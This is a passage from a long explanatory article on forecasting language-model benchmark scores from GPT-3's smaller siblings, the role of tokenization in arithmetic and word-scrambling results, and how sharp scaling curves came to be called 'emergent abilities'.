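Here x is the position on the horizontal axis, and a and b are the fitted parameters. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, where progress usually slows. The S-curves were his median guess, but he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high, because they soon start to level off, while the real scores still looked linear. He didn't fit straight lines to arithmetic, scramble or ANLI, which were clearly not on linear trends, and he also left ANLI out of the S-curves.

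The last step turns a loss L back into a number of parameters N and a number of training tokens D:

N ≈ 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.71

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations if the model reads each token once, so the computation grows as one over L to the power 22.9, where L is the loss. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by a little under 10%. The estimate is rough for models of GPT-3's size. OpenAI used about six times as many operations as the formula gives, and Finnveden attributed this to models this small still needing to read their text several times.

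### The trends and the forecast

Most groups looked reasonably linear against the logarithm of the loss, improved at similar rates, and started and ended at similar heights. The outliers were arithmetic, scramble and ANLI. The similarity surprised Finnveden because the tasks are so different, though he noted that researchers pick tests of suitable difficulty for current models, which would make the curves look alike. GPT-3 seemed to him to be in line with the trend from the smaller models, neither breaking nor accelerating it.

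He stated his forecast in terms of computation and money, with no calendar year. Below, "close to optimal" means close to the best possible score on these benchmarks, and costs are at 2020 prices.

| Increase in training computation | Finnveden's expectation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | He would be somewhat surprised if this were enough | |
| 1,000 times | The least that close-to-optimal scores seemed to need | about $1 billion |
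| 10,000 times | Might be enough | |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | More likely than not enough | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

He lowered the last figure to $10–100 billion to allow for better software and possible shortages of text, and to $1–10 billion if hardware kept getting cheaper for another five to ten years. He also warned that extrapolations get much less reliable the further they go, and that the important ones here went far.

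### Whether a narrow task has a trick

Finnveden wrote that performance on arithmetic and scramble tasks "doesn't improve at all in the beginning", then rises very fast. He attributed this to the tasks being narrow: once a model starts to get the trick, it can easily apply it every time. He thought further scaling might surprise people if the future tasks that matter are equally narrow. But he expected most of the value to come from doing well on a wide range of tasks, so he became less worried about large surprises from scaling alone.

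His description doesn't fit the word tasks very well, since most of them improved gradually. Their average few-shot score was 1.4% for the smallest model, 11.5% at 6.7B, 17.9% at 13B and 32.1% at 175B. The average score on the arithmetic tasks fits better, at 4.1%, 14.3% and 49.6% for the three largest models.

The arithmetic scores also provide a test of whether models learn a single trick for adding numbers of any length. Suppose a model adds column by column and gets each column right with a fixed probability. The 175B model's 80.4% on three-digit addition would then imply about 93% per column, and so about 75% on four digits and 70% on five. It scored 25.5% and 9.30%. By the same reasoning, the 13B model's 55.5% on two digits would imply 41% on three, but it scored 8.40%. So a single trick that works at any length can't fully explain the scores.

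The idea still holds if each extra digit requires a new trick, or makes the same trick harder to learn. Models seem to learn to add and subtract numbers of a given length at about the same size. At 13B the scores for the two operations were within about 3 points of each other at every length, and at 175B they were within 1.5 points on four and five digits. This suggests that the length of the numbers limited the models more than the operation did. One reader replied to Finnveden that the real trick was decoding the tokens that GPT-3 splits numbers and words into, which would also make length matter.

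### Forecasting GPT-3 from its smaller siblings

One way to test this kind of extrapolation is to forecast the 175B scores from the other seven models. The table below does this for TriviaQA, the smoothest task, and for four-digit addition. The straight lines are least-squares fits, and the S-curves are maximum-likelihood fits between 0 and 100%. Finnveden read the measured losses off a graph, but the loss rows use the loss that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for each model after 300 billion tokens, with the constants Finnveden used.

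| Forecast for the 175B model | TriviaQA | 4-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, against size | 88% | 0.5% |
| S-curve, against size | 87% | 2.8% |
| Straight line, against loss | 81% | 0.4% |
| S-curve, against loss | 83% | 1.8% |
| Measured | 71.2% | 25.5% |

All four TriviaQA forecasts are 10 to 17 points too high, a larger error than the smooth curve would suggest. Forecasting from loss instead of model size removes between a quarter and two fifths of the error, because loss reflects that the 175B model was trained on no more text than the smaller ones. Finnveden later noted that GPT-3 had slightly underperformed the scaling laws, so using its measured loss would lower the forecasts a little further.

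The forecasts for four-digit addition range from about 8 to 56 correct answers out of 2,000, far below the 510 that the largest model got. An S-curve can rise steeply enough to match that result, but a fit has to estimate the steepness from very few correct answers. The seven smaller models got only 16 in 14,000 attempts.

A forecaster could give more weight to the latest progress by using only the 6.7B and 13B models, which solved 3 and 8 problems. An S-curve through those two points gives 16% at 175B, which looks fairly good. But the same calculation would have given 2% if the 13B model had solved 5 problems, and 48% if it had solved 11. Differences of three problems are well within chance at these counts.

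### An estimate of 400 trillion parameters

One commenter in a forum discussion of GPT-3's arithmetic extrapolated that five-digit arithmetic might need a model with about 400 trillion parameters. The commenter based this on GPT-3's scores of about 100% on two-digit subtraction and 10% on five-digit subtraction, and on an estimate that going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters had tripled the score on two-digit multiplication, from 10% to 30%.

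The numbers are consistent if the target is five-digit multiplication. One more step of the same size would raise accuracy to about 100% on two-digit multiplication, and therefore to about 10% on five-digit multiplication. Each of the next two steps would triple the five-digit figure, to 30% and then 90%. Each step multiplies the number of parameters by 13.5, so three steps would multiply GPT-3's 175 billion parameters by about 2,400, to roughly 430 trillion.

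The weak point is the assumption that one task's growth carries over to another. The published score on two-digit multiplication quadrupled rather than tripled, from 7.05% to 29.2%, and the score on four-digit addition rose 64-fold over the same step in model size. Applying the threefold rule to four-digit addition at 13B would have given a forecast of 1.2%. The commenter also assumed that only size would change, though someone in the discussion suggested that splitting numbers into tokens differently might help drastically.

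Language models did not grow toward the estimated 400 trillion parameters in the following years. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion, and a press leak put its successor, PaLM-2, at 340 billion. Models with fewer than 400 billion parameters, a thousandth of the estimate, have since learned to add and subtract five-digit numbers reliably, some of them through extra training on arithmetic. Because the training changed too, this doesn't test what size alone would have done, but it makes the estimate a poor guide to what would be needed in practice.

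### Checking the forecasts against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

In April 2022, days after Google published PaLM's results, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added them to Finnveden's earlier graph. He did not refit the S-curves, which he had fitted to GPT-3 alone, so PaLM's results tested them as forecasts. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he inferred PaLM's position on the horizontal axis from its size and its 780 billion training tokens.

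Finnveden (2023) extended the comparison to PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in the last post of a series also titled *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. This time he fitted the curves to GPT-3 and the first PaLM together. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using. He relied on an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4's training computation.

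| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading comprehension | Finishing passages, Winograd, question answering |
| GPT-4 | ARC, challenge set | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP |

SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tests that includes WiC and CB. Winograd and WinoGrande test whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, and DROP mixes reading with arithmetic. Finnveden showed the misses on graphs and described them only as above or below the trend, without giving numbers for their size.

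PaLM's average over all groups fell on the curve, a result he called "amusingly right-on-trend". He gave this little importance because his weighting of the groups was arbitrary. PaLM-2 showed the same pattern. Google had published only one-shot scores for the model, so he compared them with the older models' one-shot scores. PaLM-2's average was consistent with the range of training computation he thought plausible. GPT-4's average over the four benchmarks was also on trend.

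This was arguably not a full success, because GPT-3 was two years old when PaLM came out, and Finnveden would have expected better training methods to lift PaLM above a curve based on size and data alone. By that standard, he thought PaLM looked more like a model below trend, and he said much the same of GPT-4. The horizontal axis had also changed. The Chinchilla researchers had found that training text should grow in proportion to model size, faster than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. When Finnveden switched to their formula in 2023, his curves predicted faster progress even before he added new scores, because the same loss now required less computation.

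The comparisons also provide little evidence about the steep curves. In his accounts of the newer results, Finnveden doesn't mention the arithmetic and scramble groups, where GPT-3's scores had departed most from a straight line. Of the three outliers, he followed up only ANLI. PaLM made impressive gains there, which he found unsurprising if the scores were following an S-curve. However, he had not drawn an S-curve for ANLI in 2020, so PaLM's results could not be used to test a forecast.

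One reader objected to the S-curves because they tie the speed at which a score leaves the floor to the speed at which it approaches the ceiling. The reader recommended joining several power laws instead, which lets the two speeds differ. Finnveden found it plausible that the early part of a curve carries no information about the late part, but he worried that his data were too noisy for a more flexible formula, which would end up extending a line through the last few points.

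### Averages and single tasks

Finnveden worked with eight models of one design. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), researchers at the institute Epoch AI collected scores for 36 model sizes across 11 designs, covering five orders of magnitude of training computation. The scores came from BIG-Bench and from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. Like Finnveden, the researchers used scaling laws to convert each model's size and amount of training text into a loss, then fitted curves of score against loss. They expressed the loss as "scaled compute", the computation needed to reach that loss with the best balance of size and text.

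They tested the fits by leaving out the models with the most scaled compute and forecasting their scores from the rest. For overall benchmark scores, S-curve forecasts one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew with distance. The jump from GPT-3 13B to 175B is slightly more than one order of magnitude, and the best TriviaQA forecast above missed by 10 points.

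Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, and the fits clearly beat both chance and a baseline that used each task's average score. But a minority of tasks, especially those scored by multiple choice, had much larger errors. Epoch AI suggested that individual tasks had seemed unpredictable in earlier analyses because those analyses covered too few models.

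Averages are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks, partly because independent errors tend to cancel. If a forecaster's errors on 25 tasks are independent and typically 12 points each, the error on the average score is typically 12 divided by the square root of 25, or 2.4 points. Steep rises at many different model sizes can also add up to a smooth curve for a benchmark, as they can for the loss.

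Both effects occur only when the tasks differ from one another. Scores on most of the ten GPT-3 arithmetic tests rise at the same one or two steps in model size, so their average is also steep and does little to help a forecaster. Finnveden's overall curve was smooth because arithmetic was only one of 11 groups, and the others had begun to improve at much smaller sizes.

Researchers at Epoch AI forecast that the overall BIG-Bench score would reach 80%, their figure for human level, at about 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26. Such a forecast could be right even if a model still failed completely at some tasks and had suddenly mastered others, so it does not show which tasks will improve. The researchers concluded that forecasting requires some earlier progress in the scores, since scores near the floor give little warning of a steep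 rise.

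## The tokenization explanation for arithmetic and word scrambling

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, was the reader who told Finnveden that the real trick was decoding the tokens. GPT-3 mostly does not receive digits or letters one by one, and Branwen thought this caused the sharp rises in both arithmetic and word scrambling.

### How the tokenizer divides numbers and words

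OpenAI built GPT-3's tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, a method that compresses text by giving frequent strings their own symbols. The vocabulary starts with single characters. The algorithm finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, which was 50,257 for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. To split a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

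Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. With GPT-2's tokenizer, "the" is one token and "Tokenization" is two, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows. The same rule applies to numbers. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, small numbers, years from about 1930 to 2020, and round values such as 10000 got their own tokens, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024). Other numbers are split with no clear pattern. For example, 710 has its own token but 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024).

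Only 2.0% of four-digit numbers are a single token, according to *bpe blues +*, a blog post about the tokenizer. Another 95.7% are two tokens, and 2.4% are three. The three-token numbers split into the first digit, the middle two digits and the last digit. The smallest of these is 4761, which becomes 4, 76 and 1, so adding 1 to 4760 changes the number of tokens as well as the last digit.

The model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and before training the embedding for 710 contains no information that it ends in zero. To add in columns, a model has to learn from its training text which digits each token contains. It also has to learn to track where the token sits in the number, because 76 stands for 760 in 4761 but would stand for 7,600 at the front of a four-digit number.

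Brown and colleagues made the same point about their word tasks, which require a model to pull tokens apart as well as rearrange them. They added that the cycled-letter task and both anagram tasks require some search, because no simple rule recovers the word from its scrambled letters. The tokenizer splits a string such as "lyinevitab" into fragments from its vocabulary, which may not match the pieces of "inevitably". In the random insertion task, by contrast, every letter of "succession" in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" has its own token, because the tokenizer does not merge letters with punctuation marks.

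*bpe blues +* calls the way tokenization represents numbers a bizarre numeral system that would be hard for a person to work out. But it also points out that tokenization had looked just as limiting for words, and GPT had done very well with words.

### Branwen's hypothesis

Branwen argued that addition and unscrambling are easy once a model has memorized enough about the contents of its tokens to "crack the BPE code" (BPE is byte-pair encoding). On this account, scores would stay near zero until the model had that knowledge and then climb quickly.

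He predicted that if models received digits or letters directly, their curves would be much smoother and much smaller models would match the 175B model. He suggested writing numbers as separate digits, training on single characters, or using BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges and so splits the same word in several ways.

Splitting numbers into separate digits could help small models without making the scaling curve less steep. Suppose it let every model do what a model 100 times larger does with ordinary tokens. Small models would then match GPT-3, but on a logarithmic axis of model size the curve would shift left and stay just as steep.

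### Separating the digits in the prompt

The easiest way to test the tokenization explanation is to rewrite the question and leave the model unchanged. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, did this with code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 for computer code. Each prompt contained three solved additions and then a new one, and they tested 100 pairs of numbers at each length. The model could add when they wrote the digits together, as Brown and colleagues had, but failed when they put a delimiter such as a comma between the digits.

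They then wrote out each step in the examples, including the digit to write down and the digit to carry. This restored some of the accuracy, but it was still lower than with the ordinary format. They speculated that the model had memorized the usual layout of such questions. Even replacing "plus" with "+" lowered its score on seven-digit numbers.

So making the digits visible isn't enough. The result is weaker evidence against Branwen's main idea, because the model had learned addition from text that seldom puts commas between individual digits. A model trained on separated digits from the start might behave differently.

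Singh and Strouse found a change of format that helped. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a newer tokenizer with a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. Here is how one addition looks when the groups start from the left, and when they start from the right:

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
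| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Grouping digits from the right splits the problem into three small sums: 8 + 3, 302 + 529 and 80 + 456. Grouping from the left misaligns the tokens, because the first token represents ten-thousands in the two numbers being added but hundred-thousands in their sum. *IGC* (2025) describes the same left-to-right grouping in Meta's Llama 3.1 and notes that a digit's place value then depends on the length of the whole number.

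Singh and Strouse could not choose the tokens directly, so they added commas every three digits from the right. They tested numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well as commas, so the familiar look of numbers like "8,302,080" did not explain the improvement. The extra length of the prompt did not explain it either, because separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help.

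When the sum had more digits than either number, as in the example above, GPT-3.5 scored only 8.25% with digits grouped from the left, and almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The misalignment first matters at the fourth digit, because 830 + 352 is 1182, and the final 2 has to go into the next token of the answer. The number of carries made little difference to accuracy. A person would find problems with many carries harder, so GPT-3.5's errors seem to have come from the tokens.

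Akyürek and Akyürek split numbers into single digits, while Singh and Strouse kept groups of up to three digits, which appeared throughout GPT-3.5's training data. This difference probably explains why separators reduced accuracy in the first study but improved it in the second.

### Training on separated digits

Researchers can also train models on different formats, which comes closer to what Branwen had in mind. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) did this with T5, a Google language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained the 220-million-parameter version on 1,000 additions in one format and then tested it on new additions, repeating each experiment with five sets of examples.

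| How the researchers wrote 832 | Addition after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 832 | Barely learned two digits; 0% from five digits |
| 8 3 2 | Fell to 0% at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (padded to a fixed length) | About 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits; failed from 20 |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

In the last format, a marker after each digit gives its place value. Separating the digits helped a great deal, but the model still had to count how far each digit was from the end of its number, and it did this less reliably as the numbers got longer. Multi-digit tokens are therefore only part of what makes long addition hard.

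The differences between formats narrowed with more training. With 10 million examples of numbers up to 30 digits long, nearly every format exceeded 99.9% accuracy, and the ordinary format reached 97.9%. A poor format mainly increased the number of examples the model needed.

Later experiments on small models trained from scratch also found that tokenization affects how models learn arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models trained on 30 million examples of each task did consistently better with single-digit tokens than with tokens of up to three digits. In a test on six-digit addition in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the embeddings came to encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when each number was split into two three-digit tokens, but encoded none of these remainders when most numbers were single tokens.

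*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares two versions of a four-layer model that differ only in their tokens. One uses a token for each digit and the other a token for each whole number up to 999. Both learned three-digit addition, with ten training runs from different random starting points, and the tokenization changed both performance and the course of training. By varying the tokens of the question and the answer separately, the researchers traced most of the effect to the answer. This does not fit well with Branwen's account, in which the difficulty lies in reading the tokens. One likely reason for the effect is that digit tokens let training correct each digit of the answer separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes the related point that, once trained, models with multi-digit tokens have to produce several digits of the answer at once, while models with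 single-digit tokens have to produce only the next digit.

Singh and Strouse found that the grouping of digits in the question also mattered. GPT-3.5 improved much less when it grouped only the answer's digits from the right than when it first repeated the question with its digits grouped that way. Both results can hold, because Singh and Strouse prompted a model that was already trained, while the 2026 experiment concerns what a model learns in training.

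Developers still tokenize numbers in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a single token for each number of up to three digits.

### Whether small models can match GPT-3

Branwen's prediction about size has held up, with a large qualification. Nogueira and colleagues trained a T5 model with 60 million parameters, about 2,900 times fewer than GPT-3, on additions of up to 60 digits. Using the place-value markers, it got 99.8% right. The main model in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had 10.6 million parameters, started from random values and used one token per character. After 10,000 examples, it added three-digit numbers with 87% accuracy,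 or 99.97% when trained to write the answer backwards. GPT-3 had scored 80.4% on a similar test.

These models had trained heavily on addition, though, while GPT-3 had learned it from general text and a few examples in the prompt. Special training accounts for much of the gain, since the 220-million-parameter T5 was nearly perfect even with the ordinary format once it had enough examples. The experiments show that addition doesn't need 175 billion parameters, but not that a small general language model would add as well as GPT-3 if its tokenizer gave each digit its own token.

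The order in which the model writes the digits matters as well as the tokens. The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers, because a carry can pass from the last digit to the first. If the model writes the last digit first, each step needs only two digits and a carry. Lee and colleagues offered this explanation for the jump from 87% to 99.97%, which involved no change in tokens.

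### Letters inside words

The evidence is more mixed for the word tasks. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that embeddings contain little information about a word's letters beyond the first, and that models rebuild this information in their middle and later layers. Models that spell words out correctly still struggle to reverse them or insert letters, which counts against the claim that the task becomes easy once a model knows which letters are in its tokens. GPT-3's results suggest the same, since even the 175B model reversed fewer than 1% of words.

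*CharBench* (2025) tested a wide range of models on counting letters in words and finding the letter at a given position. The tokenization properties it examined had no significant effect on performance, and other properties correlated more strongly with the scores. However, in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), adding spelling information to the embeddings improved models of every size tested, even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling. Tokenization probably does hold models back by hiding letters, but models still have other difficulties when the letters are available.

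### Whether separate digits give smoother curves

Branwen's prediction of smoother curves has fared worse. His account requires a model to learn which characters its tokens contain at about the size where the scores rise sharply. *Convergent Evolution* reports a result that bears on this timing. It tested whether a linear formula could recover a number's last digit from its embedding, using the 819 numbers below 1,000 that are single tokens in GPT-2. The formula was almost always right, scoring 99.9% on a scale where 0 is chance.

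That GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, about the same as the smallest GPT-3 model, which scored 2% on two-digit addition. So a model can learn the last digit of its number tokens at a much smaller size than it needs to add them. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 trained on different text, a model may store a digit without being able to use it, and the last digit isn't enough for a two-digit sum. But the measurement makes it harder to believe that the 13B model jumped to 55.5% because it had learned to decode its tokens.

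GPT-3's word tasks give similar evidence. Random insertion gives the model the letters one at a time, and the 175B model scored higher on it than on any other word task, as the hypothesis predicts. But random insertion also had the steepest curve of the five, whereas Branwen's prediction implies it should have one of the smoothest.

Nogueira and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with model size when every digit is a separate token. They trained four sizes of T5 on numbers of up to 50 digits, with place-value markers, and tested them on 60-digit numbers. The scores are percentages.

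| Task | 60M | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 97.4 |
| Subtraction, last digit first | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| Addition, first digit first | 0.4 | 86.2 | 44.2 | 98.8 |
| Subtraction, first digit first | 0.0 | 64.1 | 37.3 | 98.2 |

In the two upper rows, accuracy goes from almost nothing to nearly 90% or more in one step, which is at least as abrupt as anything in the GPT-3 paper. The figures are uncertain because accuracy in this kind of test could vary by 20 to 40 points with the random choice of training examples, and the lower rows don't rise steadily. Handling longer numbers than those in training is also a different skill from the one that Brown and colleagues tested. Still, the jumps occurred even though tokenization didn't hide any digits from the models.

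Lee and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 additions each, with spaces between the digits. Ada, the smallest, scored 0.3%, Curie 1.4% and Davinci, the largest, 34%. When the digits of the answers were reversed, the scores rose to 6.3%, 12.3% and 80.9%, but most of the gain with size still came between Curie and Davinci. All three models scored above 99% when the training examples spelled out every intermediate step, so showing the steps removed the effect of size, which separating the digits had not done.

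The small character-level model of Lee and colleagues also improved abruptly. Trained to write answers backwards, it went from failing at three-digit addition to doing it almost perfectly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. They compared this to filling in a table that has the numbers from 0 to 99 along the top and down the side, with the sum in each cell. If only a few cells are known, the rest can't be worked out, but once enough cells link the rows and columns, all the others follow. A simple table-filling program and their model both succeeded at two-digit addition after about 1,500 known sums.

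Table-filling fails if a number never appears in the known sums, but the model still added almost perfectly after the researchers removed 500 of the thousand three-digit numbers from training. The curve here is also plotted against the number of training examples, whereas all eight GPT-3 models trained on the same text. A threshold in the number of examples could produce a steep curve against model size only if larger models needed fewer examples to cross it.

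The best evidence in Branwen's favour comes from Singh and Strouse. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy rose by 8.8 points when digits were grouped from the left but by only 1.1 points when they were grouped from the right. The gap between the two methods widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presumed to be smaller than GPT-4. They suggested that larger models are better at overcoming awkward tokens, which would make a scaling curve steeper. However, scores with digits grouped from the right had almost no room to rise, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models.

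Singh and Strouse also described a "gold experiment" that would train models of the same design on the same text but with different number tokens. They thought it too expensive for university researchers. Whoever ran it would also have to decide what to hold equal, since three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens. To test the steepness of the curves, someone would have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, and the 2026 comparison of digit and whole-number tokens used only one size.

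## How the sharp curves became "emergent abilities" in 2022

For two years after the GPT-3 paper, discussion of its steep curves mostly focused on arithmetic and word scrambling. Finnveden thought these tasks had a trick to learn, while Branwen attributed the curves to how text was split into tokens. In 2022 several groups reported similar curves in other models and on dozens of other tests, and one group called the pattern "emergent abilities", which became the common term.

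### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

An early hint came in October 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family what 6 times 4 is and recorded the probability each model gave to each number. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave some weight to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size, yet Henighan and colleagues also described qualitative "phases of learning". Both descriptions fit the measurements, though a single question is weak evidence.

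In February 2022 Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, focused on that contrast, arguing that general performance improves predictably with scale while performance on one task can change abruptly. The predictability encourages companies to invest, because they can work out in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be overall, but they remain unsure what else it will be able to do.

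Their first example was GPT-3's arithmetic, such as three-digit addition. They described a sharp transition somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, depending on the operation and the number of digits. That is a wide range for a sharp transition, since the largest model is 26 times the size of the 6.7B model and only the 13B model lies between them.

Wei and colleagues found a similar jump in DeepMind's Gopher on the MMLU exam questions. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. GPT-3 showed a smaller jump on the same test. But the gap in size between the two largest models is even wider for Gopher than for GPT-3. Gopher's second-largest model has 7.1 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues put its score at about chance level. If it scored 25%, the gain to 60% is about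 6.6 points per doubling of size, no faster than GPT-3's smooth gains on TriviaQA. Without models in between, the data can't show whether the score rose much faster over part of that range.

Gaps between models can't explain the third example, where the jump came between two models only a factor of two apart in size. A family of Google models that write computer programs solved 6% of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. However, the score only roughly doubled along with the size, and a score that grows in proportion to size always looks flat and then steep when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

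### The argument about safety

Ganguli and colleagues thought abrupt gains made it harder to assure the safety of large models. If small models lack an ability, testing them will not reveal it. Arithmetic is harmless, but harmful abilities might appear in the same way, and developers might discover them only after release.

Ganguli and colleagues' measurements of harm showed less sign of abrupt change than the arithmetic results did. They asked Anthropic's models to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, a task they said language models should never be used for. Accuracy rose with model size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that scores the risk of reoffending. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. For COMPAS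 the ratio was 1.92. Ganguli and colleagues described the models' ratio as increasing smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, and the toxicity of the models' text also rose smoothly.

They had no example of a harmful ability that stayed at zero and then rose sharply, but inferred the possibility from arithmetic, exam questions and programming. The experiment does support a different worry, that a model can have a harmful ability nobody has thought to test, which would be a problem even if every curve were smooth. Ganguli went further in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), citing a test of social bias on which, he said, "larger models abruptly become more biased."

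### How BIG-Bench scored the curves

These arguments relied on a few tests, and BIG-Bench, published in June 2022, provided many more. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers contributed to the benchmark's 204 tasks. The organisers were especially interested in abilities that appeared suddenly. Performance improved smoothly on most tasks and did not improve at all on some. The organisers found sudden jumps, which they called breakthroughs, on about 5% of the tasks, or roughly ten.

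They sorted the curves by linearity and by breakthroughness, the steepness measure from the invented five-model example. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. I is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the best-scoring model is smaller than the worst-scoring one. Eight models give seven steps, so a score that rises by the same amount each time gets 7 for both linearity and breakthroughness. If all the gain comes in a single step, that step dominates the mean but does not affect the median, so linearity falls to the square root of 7, about 2.6, and breakthroughness becomes very large.

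The GPT-3 few-shot scores from 2020 show how the formulas behave:

| Task | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Cycled letters | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Reversed words | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| LAMBADA | 4.6 | 10 |
| Random insertion | 4.1 | 28 |
| 2-digit addition | 4.1 | 33 |
| 3-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |
| 4-digit addition | 2.7 | 510 |
| 5-digit addition | 2.7 | undefined |

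The ranking mostly matches how the curves look, but the numbers can be misleading. Three-digit addition gets about ten times the breakthroughness of two-digit addition, although two-digit addition had the fastest gain per doubling of any task. The difference comes from the bottom of the curves. The median step in three-digit addition is 0.25 percentage points, or five problems out of 2,000. If chance had made it ten problems, the breakthroughness would have halved. In five-digit addition the median step is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Reversed words, which no GPT-3 model could do, rates about the same as TriviaQA because neither measure depends on how high the scores are.

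*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) also found the two measures insufficient for identifying trends. The researchers applied them to BIG-Bench results from OPT, a family of models with sizes similar to GPT-3's, and checked the curves by eye as well. They also tracked individual models' scores on six breakthrough tasks during training. The scores were noisy, but the models learned the tasks gradually.

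The breakthrough tasks have no common subject. Quanta Magazine's examples include three-digit addition, unscrambling words, reading the International Phonetic Alphabet, spotting offensive remarks in a mixture of Hindi and English, and matching Swahili proverbs to English ones. The tasks seem to be alike in how a model has to answer and how the researchers score it. Zhao and colleagues, citing BIG-Bench, write that skills made up of several parts can lead to breakthroughs, and that scores on multiple-choice tests can jump once a model learns the answer format. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that the jumps disappeared when the BIG-Bench researchers used smoother metrics that gave partial credit.

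One BIG-Bench task is to name the film that a row of emojis describes. The smallest models produced nonsense, medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. When the organisers made the task multiple-choice, accuracy rose more gradually with size, so the abrupt rise was partly due to the question format.

### The definition and the list

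Wei and colleagues, from Google, Stanford, DeepMind and the University of North Carolina, named the pattern "emergent abilities", also in June 2022. They took the idea of emergence from an essay by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had drawn on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different". They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Performance stays near random until some critical scale and then rises to substantially above random, which they compared to a phase transition.

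They also counted a technique as emergent if it did not help, or did harm, until models reached a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at about 100 billion parameters. The threshold could be much lower, as with eight-digit addition, where extra training to write out the intermediate steps helped once models reached 40 million parameters.

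To find out how common the pattern was, two members of the team sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks in their version by hand. Their lists come to:

| Shape of the curve | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat (no model better than random) | 45 |
| Other (noisy, worse with size, too few questions) | 40 |

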